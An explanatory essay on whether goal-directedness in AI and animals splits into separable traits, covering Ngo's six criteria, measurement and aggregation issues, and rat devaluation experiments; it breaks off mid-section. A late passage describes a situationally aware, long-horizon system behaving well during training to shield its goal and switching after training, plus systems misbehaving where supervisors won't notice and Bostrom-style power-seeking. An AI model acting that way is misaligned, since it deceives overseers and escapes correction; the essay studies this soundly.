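# Goal-directedness as several separable traits

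## What it means to split goal-directedness into traits

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects and adjusts its behaviour to bring about particular outcomes. Psychologists use the idea to distinguish deliberate action from habit, and biologists apply it to organisms. AI safety researchers study it because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue an outcome persistently and effectively. People mostly speak of it as a single quantity, as when they say that a chess program has more of it than a calculator. On another view, it is a family of traits that includes planning ahead, choosing actions by their consequences and keeping to one purpose over time, and a system can have much of one trait and little of another.

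Comparing two machines shows why it is hard to treat goal-directedness as a single quantity. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, examines long sequences of possible moves before it plays one, but nothing beyond the end of the game affects its choice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it, starts up from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level varies. It hardly looks ahead, but it keeps cleaning a real floor for as long as its motor lasts. If goal-directedness is one quantity, there must be a fact about how the two machines compare, even if nobody knows it. If it is several, then AlphaGo plans more, the vacuum cleaner persists longer, and there may be no further fact about which is more goal-directed overall.

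A trait, or dimension, is one component of goal-directedness that can in principle be high while others are low. A profile lists a system's level on each trait instead of summing them into one score. Chai and Railton picture each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the philosopher Leonard Dung has argued for profiles of AI systems in particular. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) profiles AlphaGo on four scales from 0 to 5, with 3 for autonomy, 2 for the complexity of its goals, and 1 each for generality and effect on its environment.

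There is no agreed list of traits. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* lists six, while *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists three (rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence). *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions of being an agent.

All of this has to stay apart from capability, which is what a system can do when it fully applies itself, as distinct from what it tends to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built the distinction into a formula:

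goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose that random choice gives 15 cm on average, that the model could reach 17 cm if it used all its measuring skill, and that it builds 16 cm. Its score is 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random choice that its skill allowed. A model with less measuring skill would score 1 if it used all the skill it had. Everitt and colleagues found that every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each block only once.

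The formula needs an estimate of capability, and a poor estimate makes the result unreliable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may fail consistently because the task is beyond its ability, not because it lacks the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more radical doubt. It argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, since each reflects only how well some formal model fits the system. If so, that doesn't favor a profile of six numbers over a single score, because both depend on the observer's model.

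### Three senses of "separable"

Traits are separable in concept if one can describe a system that has the first and lacks the second without contradiction. Planning means considering possible sequences of actions before acting, and consequentialism, in the sense that matters here, means choosing actions mainly by the value of their outcomes. These two pass easily: a program could list a thousand routes and take the first in alphabetical order. Other pairs pass in one direction only. Scale is how far in time and space the outcomes lie that affect a system's choices, and its extent in time is the horizon. If no outcome affects the choices, there is no horizon to speak of, so scale requires some consequentialism, though consequentialism requires no great scale. (The "time horizon" that AI researchers often report is a measure of capability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines it as the length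 of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a fixed reliability such as 50%.)

Traits are statistically separable if they vary independently across a population of systems, so whether they are separable depends on the population. Language models trained by similar methods on growing budgets might well improve on every trait together, while a sample that included insects and vacuum cleaners showed no such pattern. Factor analysis, a technique for finding how few underlying quantities can account for many correlated scores, addresses only this statistical sense of separability.

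Researchers can also test whether two traits are separate by trying to change one without changing the other. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, sets out a strict version of this test. An experimenter must find one factor that changes A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. In an experiment that Sternberg describes, people saw a digit and responded as fast as they could with the hand it indicated. Lower image quality added 34 milliseconds to the time before the motor cortex began to favour one hand, and only 1 millisecond to the time after that. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one added 21 milliseconds to the later stage and 4 to the earlier one. Sternberg also warns that "no significant effect" is weak evidence of no effect, because a small and noisy experiment will miss real effects. The experimenter has to show that any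 remaining effect is too small to matter.

Traits can be causally separable even when they are not statistically separable. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, but a bad fracture can shorten just one of them. The correlation between traits is useful for predicting what the next system will be like. An engineer who wants a system with long plans and a short horizon needs causal separability, which a strong correlation among existing systems does not rule out.

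Work on language-model agents comes close to meeting half of Sternberg's test. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that required a stated number of finished items. The agents took plausible individual steps but stopped before the count was complete. In some settings, agents under standard control software finished no jobs, and software that tracked the outstanding work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. So a change outside the model can increase persistence. Completing the test would require showing that the quality of the individual steps stayed the same, and that some different change improves the steps without making the agent persist.

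### Dissociations, and how difficulty imitates them

Neuropsychologists have inferred separate abilities from patterns of brain damage for decades. In a dissociation, one trait is impaired or absent while another is intact. A double dissociation shows this in both directions, usually in two patients. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two famous patients whose memory was tested against the dominant model of the 1960s, in which every lasting memory passed through a short-term store first. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the model, since long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed and something more. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material at a normal rate. This contradicted the model, and when the psychologist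 Tim Shallice first heard of KF's pattern from a colleague, he replied that it was theoretically impossible.

HM's case alone would not have settled much. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so damage to a single reading system affects them first, and the patient's difficulty is not evidence that the brain has a separate system for them. Davies, following Shallice, calls this kind of apparent dissociation a "resource artefact".

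The same doubt applies to some findings about AI. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a signal inside a coding model that represents the next sub-task. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. The signal also lasted while the model wrote the code for the sub-task. But models of the size they studied did not robustly hold to a sub-goal when something unexpected got in the way. Persistence over time and persistence against obstacles therefore seem to be separate traits. However, persisting against obstacles may simply be harder, and ruling that out would require a system with the opposite pattern, which holds to a sub-goal despite obstacles but not over time.

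Two patients with opposite patterns of performance can look like evidence for two separate systems when there is only one. Suppose both tasks depend on a single system, and that performance on Task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95 on Task 1 and 70 on Task 2, and a severely damaged patient 20 and 40. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both tasks, as we would expect if they differed only in the amount of damage. Shallice therefore compares the patients with each other on each task, and requires that A outscore B on one and B outscore A on the other. A single resource can't produce that result as long as having more of it never makes performance worse.

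A crossing is still not proof of two separate mechanisms. Davies treats double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, and Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is more sceptical. In his example, one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, yet both digest the two foods with the same digestive system apart from some small chemical detail. This seems right as a warning against inferring mechanisms from performance, but it weakens the case for profiles much less. Tolerance of prawns and tolerance of peanuts are different traits, whatever lies underneath, and an average food-tolerance score would not show which food is dangerous to which person.

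### One scale, a ladder or a free profile

Traits could fit together in at least three ways. They could form a single scale, where every trait reflects the same underlying quantity and all of them rise together. They could form a ladder, where systems gain traits in a fixed order and no system has a higher trait without all the lower ones. Or they could form a free profile, where any combination can occur.

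If six traits are each either present or absent, a free profile allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A strict ladder allows only 7, from no traits, to the lowest one, to the lowest two, and so on up to all six. The ladder is testable because it rules out the other 57 combinations. A single well-documented system that has a higher trait but lacks a lower one would refute it, much as KF refuted the old model of memory. No single case can count against the free profile, since it rules out nothing, so its defenders have to show that many of the combinations exist or could be built. An intermediate structure, in which scale requires consequentialism and the other traits vary freely, allows 48 combinations.

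A single scale also yields only 7 combinations if each trait appears once the underlying quantity passes some threshold, so a table of which traits are present cannot be used to distinguish it from a ladder. Interventions can distinguish them, because the top trait on a ladder can be removed without removing the others, whereas a single scale has only the underlying quantity to remove.

Engineers often describe autonomy in levels, the best known being the levels of automation for cars. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object that such levels treat autonomy as one spectrum, when a robot may manage by itself on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space. Yet the same paper proposes its own single scale, which sorts agents into zero, intermediate and high agency by how much their actions can influence what they will later observe.

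### What a single score can and cannot do

Turning a profile into a score requires a rule for combining the traits, and the score depends heavily on which rule is used. Three imaginary systems, each rated from 0 to 1 on planning and on horizon, illustrate this.

| System | Planning | Horizon | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
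| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

A and B score equally if we take the mean of their traits, but B scores well above A if we take the product or the minimum. The mean lets strong planning make up for a short horizon, while the minimum depends only on the weakest trait. The right choice depends on what the score is for, so it can't be determined by examining A and B.

C dominates B, meaning that it scores higher on both traits, so it ranks higher under any rule that rewards higher levels. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so ranking them requires weights. With a weighted mean, A outranks C only if planning carries more than 62.5% of the weight. The ranking can also depend on the units. Squaring every horizon score keeps the systems in the same order on that trait, so C still dominates B, but it breaks the tie between A and B by changing their means to 0.455 and 0.375.

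We can seldom use dominance to decide which of two systems is more goal-directed when there are many independent traits. For two systems drawn at random, the chance that one beats the other on all six traits is 1 in 32.

Existing schemes make these choices, sometimes without drawing attention to them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* presents agents as profiles, but its rating for an agent's effect on the world combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. Complete control of a simulation, intermediate control through human intermediaries and slight control of physical objects all rate level 3. In effect the table adds the two factors, except that an agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) goes further and combines subscores for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over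 time and coherence into one composite score, then uses fixed thresholds to convert that score into one of five levels. Volition and commitment alone, at five levels each, have 25 possible combinations.

There are decent reasons to combine the traits into a single score. A buyer has to choose one model, and a regulator has to decide whether a system falls under a rule. A rule based on the separate traits ("planning above this level and horizon above that one") gets complicated when there are six of them, and a single score is easier to publish and to contest. When the traits correlate strongly, a single score also predicts well and loses little information.

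Everitt and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. Their eight models ranked in roughly the same order across four block-building tasks. The order also held, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when they measured willingness to rebuild a fallen tower or counted the measurements each model took. A single score would have given someone choosing among those eight most of the information. But all of the tasks measured effort on a short job that the prompt assigned, and none varied how far ahead the outcomes lay. The stable ranking therefore doesn't show whether a model that works hard at stacking blocks also has a long horizon.

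## Ngo's six criteria

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, listed the six traits in 2020 while examining whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, would gain too much power over people. Such systems might seek power as a means to another goal, seek it for its own sake, or be given it by people without seeking it. Most of the debate had concerned power as a means, and rested on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis that certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for many final goals.

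Ngo argues that the thesis gives reason to fear only agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from power, and which keep pursuing power even when that leads to extreme outcomes. It is hard to tell how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about distant goals, because evolution also gave us a drive towards power itself. So the fact that people earn and save money for later use, and can imagine doing so far more cleverly, doesn't show that any intelligent system would be like this. Humans conquered the world through many individuals each inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, without anyone planning over centuries.

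### Having a goal of one's own

Ngo distinguishes a system's own goals from its design objective, which is whatever its designers or evolution selected it to do well. Insects sustain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and no insect needs to understand the colony's purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thought the phrase also described the image classifiers of 2020, and probably AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that play complex video games. A trading program could likewise become very good at making money without understanding how its trades affect society. It could gain a great deal of power this way without aiming to.

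Ngo considers three existing accounts of what it takes to have a goal and finds each of them insufficient. One is expected utility theory, formalised by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. But practically any behaviour fits this description. A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly if we assign 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* makes the same point, and argues that we can't infer that a system is goal-directed from its intelligence alone.

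Dennett's own account is the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Ngo replies that this works only if we already know roughly which goals the system is likely to have, as we do for people and familiar machines but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter defended Dennett by arguing that goals have a special structure, such as being simple to state, which leaves fewer candidates than one might fear. The commenter granted that the stance provides no way to compute how goal-directed a system is.

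Both accounts look only at behaviour, and Ngo thinks this leaves out agents that try to achieve something but choose badly. A beginner at chess wants to win, but her moves alone may not show it. Finding such an agent's goals requires looking at how it thinks, as the third account does. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces such a network, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Ngo finds the definition promising but asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objects that it does not distinguish people, who plan, from gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly nudges a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score.

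### The traits and what it is like to lack them

Ngo instead specifies the kinds of thinking that a goal-directed system does. He treats each of the six traits as a matter of degree and offers the list as a starting point.

A system is self-aware, in Ngo's sense, if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A system that learned only from third-person data could build a sophisticated model of the world that left itself out, although we find it hard to imagine intelligence without a first-person view. Ngo suggests that an advanced language model or physics model might be like this. Another reader of the report replied that a system that learns by experiment keeps encountering the effects of its own outputs, so it will tend to model itself. Ngo's example works best for a system that only observes.

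Ngo defines planning by how wide a range of plans a system considers and whether that range includes long plans. People often have this ability but don't use it. Training might also restrict the kinds of plan a system considers. Ngo imagines a question-answering system whose plans all consist of solving one subproblem after another. He mentions myopic training as a deliberate attempt to build in such restrictions, with the aim of producing a system that considers only the near-term results of its actions.

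In Ngo's list, consequentialism means choosing between those plans by their outcomes. He gives humans as an example of a system that partly lacks it, because we often obey moral rules regardless of the consequences and refuse to endorse certain kinds of reasoning. A commenter thought humans were much less consequentialist than that, since they also act out of habit, instinct or imitation, or because they find the action itself rewarding.

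Ngo describes scale as sensitivity to large and distant effects. An agent that lacks it may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Developers always train systems in small environments, so a system can only acquire large-scale goals by generalising beyond them. Ngo thinks this is quite likely because it happened in humans. Evolution never favoured people who cared about events centuries away, yet some people now hope to influence the world for millennia.

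Coherence means that the whole system works to carry out the single plan it judges best. People lack it when a considered aim conflicts with an impulse, or when their goals change a lot over time. These conflicts may be an accident of our evolutionary history, but Ngo doesn't rule out an AI developing separate modules with conflicting aims.

Flexibility is adapting a plan as circumstances change instead of repeating the same pattern. An agent might lack it because one initial plan was usually good enough in the environment where it learned, or because planning took time away from acting. Ngo calls the resulting behaviour "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. Division of labour could also make an agent inflexible. If many AIs form a plan together and one carries it out, that one may be unable to rethink the plan when something goes wrong.

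### Calculators, navigators and animals

Ngo applies the list to several systems. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers according to traffic, and may have some of the other traits slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. AGI, as people have traditionally imagined it, has all six traits.

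The verdict on the navigator is surprising, but it makes sense if planning covers only plans for the system's own behaviour. The navigator compares many sequences of turns, which sounds more like planning than like anything else on the list, but the driver makes those turns. The navigator's own behaviour is displaying a route, and it doesn't consider long sequences of displays.

This also matters for Ngo's claim that a question-answering system, or oracle, could lack either planning or consequentialism. The reader who objected to the example about self-awareness also objected here, arguing that an oracle that answers questions about the results of long-term action would have to plan on someone else's behalf. That seems right, but an oracle that can plan need not choose its own answers by planning their effects. It could work out an excellent invasion plan on request without considering what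 would happen after it answered. The answer would look much the same if the oracle had chosen it for its effects, so observers would have trouble telling the two kinds of oracle apart.

Even a complete profile of an AI's traits would not settle how risky it is, because the risk also depends on what its goals are. An AI with all six traits might never seek influence if its goal is to remain subordinate to humans, while one with few of the traits might seek power if it wants power for its own sake. The same reader doubted the first example, arguing that a system determined to stay subordinate might seek influence to make sure that it could.

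### Groups as agents

Ngo also applies the criteria to groups of AIs, since his definitions don't require all the traits to be inside one neural network. Suppose one AI proposes long plans but can't judge them, another predicts and scores outcomes but proposes nothing, and a third carries out whatever plan scores highest. None of them is very goal-directed alone, but together they consider many plans, choose one by its predicted outcomes and act on it. Averaging the members' goal-directedness would miss this, because the group's traits come from how its members are connected. Ngo thinks this specialisation might improve safety, since developers might be able to deploy some of the members without the rest.

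The benefit depends on nobody else making the missing connections. One reader imagined a mediocre stock-trading program that asks a superhuman oracle with no goals how to maximise its profits. The combined system would have the trader's goal and the oracle's skill. It's also much easier to attach a goal-directed program to a capable system than to build the capable system. An oracle's lack of consequentialism is therefore weak protection once other people can use it.

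How members learn to interact also affects a group's profile. If developers train AIs mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be goal-directed, even if no member is. Competition during training would make the group less coherent and could make its members seek more influence in the short term, since each would have learned to outdo the others. Copies of a single agent should understand one another well and largely share goals, so we might learn most of what we need to know about the group by examining the original. AIs that never trained together would have to cooperate by generalising from other skills. Ngo finds that case hard to imagine, because human brains are so well adapted to living in groups.

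Humanity is the most striking of these examples. It took over the world over the course of thousands of years, without a unified plan. A group can therefore become very powerful while scoring low on coherence, if enough of its members seek influence locally.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Filan asked how much the difference between single and collective AGI matters. Ngo answered that it probably makes little difference to alignment, by which he meant making systems obedient. If one AGI is aligned, its copies will be too, and if it isn't, having many of them won't help. This holds for copies but not for the planner, the scorer and the executor, where studying any one member would reveal little about what the group will do.

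### Why intelligence might not bring the traits with it

Ngo's underlying claim is that goal-directedness is a set of abilities that develop only if training selects for them, and that it doesn't emerge just because systems become more intelligent. He could imagine language models improving until they answered questions that no human could, while still having none of the six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does a great deal of useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

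He cites Moravec's paradox as evidence, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research seems hard to us and wanting things seems effortless, so an AI that does research might be easier to build than one that has desires. Understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because our ancestors had to act to survive. In the interview with Filan, Ngo said that humans have a comparative advantage in expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting, but not in mathematics. He hoped that AI systems might have the opposite pattern, and surpass us at useful and relatively harmless work before they surpass us at seeking power.

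He also pointed out that selection doesn't produce every trait that would help a creature score well. People have bred dogs for various qualities for thousands of years, and in an abstract sense a dog that took over the world could get a perfect score on all of them, but dogs haven't developed in that direction. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because no dog is capable of taking over the world, so breeders never had the chance to reward an attempt.

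Ngo concedes that several pressures work in the opposite direction. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment. If developers train AGI in a similar way, for instance by rewarding it in a complex simulated world, agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions will usually do better. Competition adds to this pressure, because an agent has to adapt its plans to its rivals' actions and gains from looking further ahead than they do. He adds that the overall effect of competition is hard to predict, and that among humans it also led to altruism.

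Ngo also expects economic pressure to favour the methods that produce the most goal-directed systems, if several methods would work. A question-answering system with the goal of helping its users understand the world could be much more useful than one that only answers accurately, because it could find ways of helping that nobody trained it in. An agent that can modify itself would have an incentive to become more goal-directed, since that would help it achieve its goals, whatever they are.

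These points support causal separability more than statistical separability. If Ngo is right, developers could train an intelligent system without the six traits. But the systems they build may well acquire most of the traits together, because the same environments and customers reward them all. He also expects intelligence to make each trait easier to acquire. His view is therefore consistent with a strong correlation between intelligence and goal-directedness among existing systems. Developers would refute it if they repeatedly trained systems only to answer questions and found that they had become goal-directed anyway.

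A commenter linked this to Ben Garfinkel's objection to the older arguments about AI risk. Those arguments establish that most possible goals would have terrible results if a powerful agent pursued them without limit. But developers don't pick minds at random from all possible minds, so the arguments also need a reason to think that we will build agents with large-scale goals. Ngo liked the connection but said he had instead wanted a definition of agency that could describe a highly agentic system with no large-scale goals. This is why scale is a separate item on the list.

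### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism add up to an optimiser under another name. In the commenter's view, a system with all three traits plans towards some objective while knowing that it is part of the world, and we still have to explain what it means for the system to have that objective. Ngo replied that he objected to Hubinger's definition because it requires an explicitly represented objective function. His own definition requires only that the system represent the values of its choices, though he wasn't sure how much of an improvement this was. The commenter answered that Ngo had hidden the difficulty without solving it, while Hubinger's definition at least made it easy to see.

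The commenter's argument seems stronger. A game-playing network can assign a value to each available move without containing a separate description of winning, so the two definitions do differ. But a system that acts from habit can also assign values to its actions, based on what brought rewards in the past, without considering outcomes. Habit would therefore count as consequentialism unless the values have to come from predicted outcomes. In that case, the system needs some way of telling good outcomes from bad ones, which again raises the question of how it represents its objective.

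The same commenter asked what it means for a choice to be "sensitive" to large-scale effects. It might mean preferring long-term plans, not discounting the future, or caring equally about things near and far. Ngo meant only that differences in long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what the agent does now. This is a very weak requirement, as the commenter noticed. Suppose two agents can each secure a benefit worth 100 units in ten years. One discounts the future by 1% a year and values the benefit at about 90 units today. The other discounts by 50% a year and values it at about 0.1. Both are sensitive to the benefit in Ngo's sense, since even 0.1 units can decide between otherwise equal options. But only the first would make a serious sacrifice for it. A useful measure of scale therefore has to record how much weight an agent gives distant outcomes, as well as whether it gives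 them any.

On coherence, the commenter doubted that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. Ngo agreed, and said that an agent can count as goal-directed without a perfect score on every trait. It needs to keep a goal for more than a few minutes, and the whole system has to be working towards it. An agent can be unified at each moment but unstable, for example if it puts all its parts to work on a new project every hour. It can also be stable but divided, if it spends years torn between the same two ambitions. A single coherence score would hide the difference between these cases.

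Ngo gave a similar answer about planning. The commenter thought that a system that considers only certain kinds of plan could still be goal-directed, and that the restriction mainly makes it harder for the system to carry out a deceptive plan. Ngo replied that a system lacking one trait is less goal-directed but can still be goal-directed to some degree. He said that people often consider only actions they have seen others take, which makes them less goal-directed than they could be.

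The longest exchange concerned two of Bostrom's thought experiments. In one, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture then unproved, converts the solar system into computing hardware. In the other, an AI that manages a factory starts turning the Earth into paperclips. A commenter asked whether these cases show that even a modest goal leads an AI to seek power.

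Ngo answered that the examples don't explain what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose that developers reward a system whenever it solves a mathematical problem, and that during training it can only think, with no chance to seize resources. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any available means, or only by thinking, and it would receive the same reward either way. He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad term, because he was describing how the agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, and finds that this would first require world peace, gives up on the cup rather than pursuing world peace. Ngo attributed this to the way concepts depend on context, not to good values.

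Another commenter accepted the distinction but attributed it to planning, which is already one of Ngo's criteria. One system might try to prove the Riemann hypothesis by thinking, while another first seizes power and turns the galaxy into a supercomputer. The two may have the same goal and differ because the second considers more varied and more ambitious plans.

The scope of an agent's goals may differ from the scope of the means it will consider. An agent might want only a finished proof by next week and still be willing to use the whole planet to get it. If this is possible, giving AI systems small goals offers less protection than Ngo's original argument suggests, and safety also depends heavily on whether they learn which means are off limits.

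Ngo's reply relies on agents not stretching their goals in this way. He gives the example of someone who could order ten coffees instead of one to be surer of getting a cup. Most people wouldn't, even if they could easily afford it, because they think of the task as getting a coffee, not as maximising the probability of having one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports a contrary argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AGI could threaten human survival. Yudkowsky expects more intelligent agents to come closer to maximising expected utility, and a maximiser never regards a goal as safely achieved. If each order has an independent 90% chance of arriving, two orders raise the probability of coffee to 99% and three to 99.9%. An agent that cares only about having coffee, and for which extra orders cost nothing,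 always gains by placing another. The disagreement is about whether intelligence turns "get a coffee" into "make it as certain as possible that I get a coffee", and the thought experiments alone can't settle that.

### Whether the six are independent

One commenter asked whether a system needs self-awareness and planning before it can be consequentialist. Ngo's wording raises this question, at least for planning, because he defines consequentialism as a way of choosing between plans, coherence as unity behind the best plan, and flexibility as adapting plans. If all three require planning, and scale requires consequentialism, then only 26 of the 64 combinations of traits are possible. That is still far more than the 7 that a strict ladder allows, but every other trait except self-awareness would depend on planning.

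Ngo's examples suggest a looser reading, in which consequentialism, coherence and flexibility don't require planning. He credits most animals with self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, and doesn't mention planning. If consequentialism can apply to single actions, it doesn't require planning, since an animal could choose between two actions by their expected results without considering any longer sequence. An animal's parts can also work towards one end without it comparing plans (coherence), and it can change course without having had a plan to revise (flexibility). Only scale still firmly depends on another criterion, consequentialism, which brings the number of possible combinations back to 48.

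Filan described the traits to Ngo as sliders, any of which might be set low, and contrasted this with Yudkowsky's view that there is one natural way for a system to shape the world coherently. Ngo said that he agreed with Yudkowsky more than their published debate suggested. He argued that a capable agent has to reason about intermediate steps towards its goals and abstract from particular cases. As these abilities grow, it becomes less natural for the agent to make an exception for humans, or to generalise about everything except the size of its own goals. But Ngo doubted whether the traits are so closely linked in systems that are only somewhat better than humans, or even much better, at tasks such as research.

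He had also become sceptical of myopic training, which he had suggested in 2020 as one way a system might end up with restricted plans. He told Filan that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and that he had seen no convincing account of how to apply that pressure without making the system care about the long term. This weakens the case for separating capability from horizon but doesn't remove it, because his doubt concerns competence at long tasks, and a system could be superb at short ones without any such pressure.

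### The list after 2022

Ngo's paper with Chan and Mindermann replaces the six traits with a shorter set of properties. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI relies on a similarly short list of conditions. Instead of self-awareness, Ngo and colleagues use situational awareness, a term they take from Ajeya Cotra. It means identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its current situation, and using that knowledge to choose actions. A system with high situational awareness would know, for example, which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. Ngo and colleagues expect situational awareness to require a partial model of oneself, but not introspection or consciousness.

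Unlike the 2020 version, this property comes with tests. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 two-option questions about itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights, and it answered 85% correctly. They also showed it the openings of ten news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data, and it was right about all ten. When they removed every explicit date, it made one mistake, gave three ambiguous answers, and got the rest right by using clues such as a person having changed jobs. The sample of articles is small, and OpenAI may have told the model its cut-off date in a prompt that users couldn't see. Both tests also prompted the model to think about itself, whereas Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that use such knowledge unprompted.

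The paper combines planning and consequentialism into a single property, planning towards internally represented goals. A system has this property if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead using a learned model of its environment, and estimates the reward using another learned model. The paper also considers a stricter definition, closer to Hubinger's, but notes that it is hard to say precisely what would satisfy it. The commenter's problem about representing an objective therefore remained open.

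Scale widens from the 2020 trait into a broadly scoped goal, one that applies over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and Ngo and colleagues treat this as a small example of a goal broadening its scope. But following instructions in a new language doesn't require a longer horizon, so breadth of task and length of horizon could vary separately. Coherence and flexibility are no longer listed separately. The word "consistently" covers part of coherence, and acting on a goal in unfamiliar situations covers part of flexibility.

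The shorter list makes it easier to see what each property contributes to risk. Ngo and colleagues point out that, even without planning or a broadly scoped goal, a system could learn to misbehave only where its supervisors won't notice. It only needs to detect that training rewards different behaviour in different situations.

A longer horizon makes a different kind of failure possible, in which a system hides its goal during training. Suppose that a situationally aware system favours action B, while training rewards action A. If it considers only immediate results, it does B, and training changes it until it does A. If it looks far enough ahead, it does A throughout training to protect its goal from modification, then switches to B once training is over. The second system is more dangerous and shows no misbehaviour for training to correct, although the two start with the same goal and situational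 awareness and differ only in horizon.

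## Rats and devalued food: separating goal-directed action from habit

An animal may repeat an action because it expects a good outcome, or because the action brought reward in the past. Either would keep a hungry rat pressing a lever that delivers food, so the two are hard to tell apart while circumstances stay the same. Psychologists therefore change how much the rat values the food and watch whether it keeps pressing. Its behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on what the outcome is worth now, and habitual if it repeats what brought reward before, regardless of the outcome's current worth.

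The distinction between goal-directed action and habit goes back to two rival theories of learning. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so that seeing a lever comes to trigger pressing it. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns what its action leads to. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Tolman's theory predicts that a rat will press less if it stops wanting the food, or if pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's theory, the rat has learned nothing about the food itself, so a change in the food's value can't affect its pressing until it presses again and experiences the result.

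### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson introduced a test of the two theories in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. Then, away from the lever, they let some rats eat pellets and made them ill afterwards. Other rats fell ill after eating the second food. Researchers usually induce the illness by injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than rats with an aversion to the second food.

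The rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now repulsive. They hadn't learned to associate pressing with nausea, because the lever was absent when they became ill. Illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

The test must be run without food, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat acting purely from habit would soon press less after tasting a pellet it now disliked. In a later experiment, reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much in extinction as rats without one, so their pressing was habitual. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A researcher who ran only that second test would have wrongly concluded that their pressing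 was goal-directed.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Another test leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes the action pointless. In contingency degradation, which Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, lists among the standard tests, the experimenter raises the chance of getting the food without acting. A simple measure of contingency is

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

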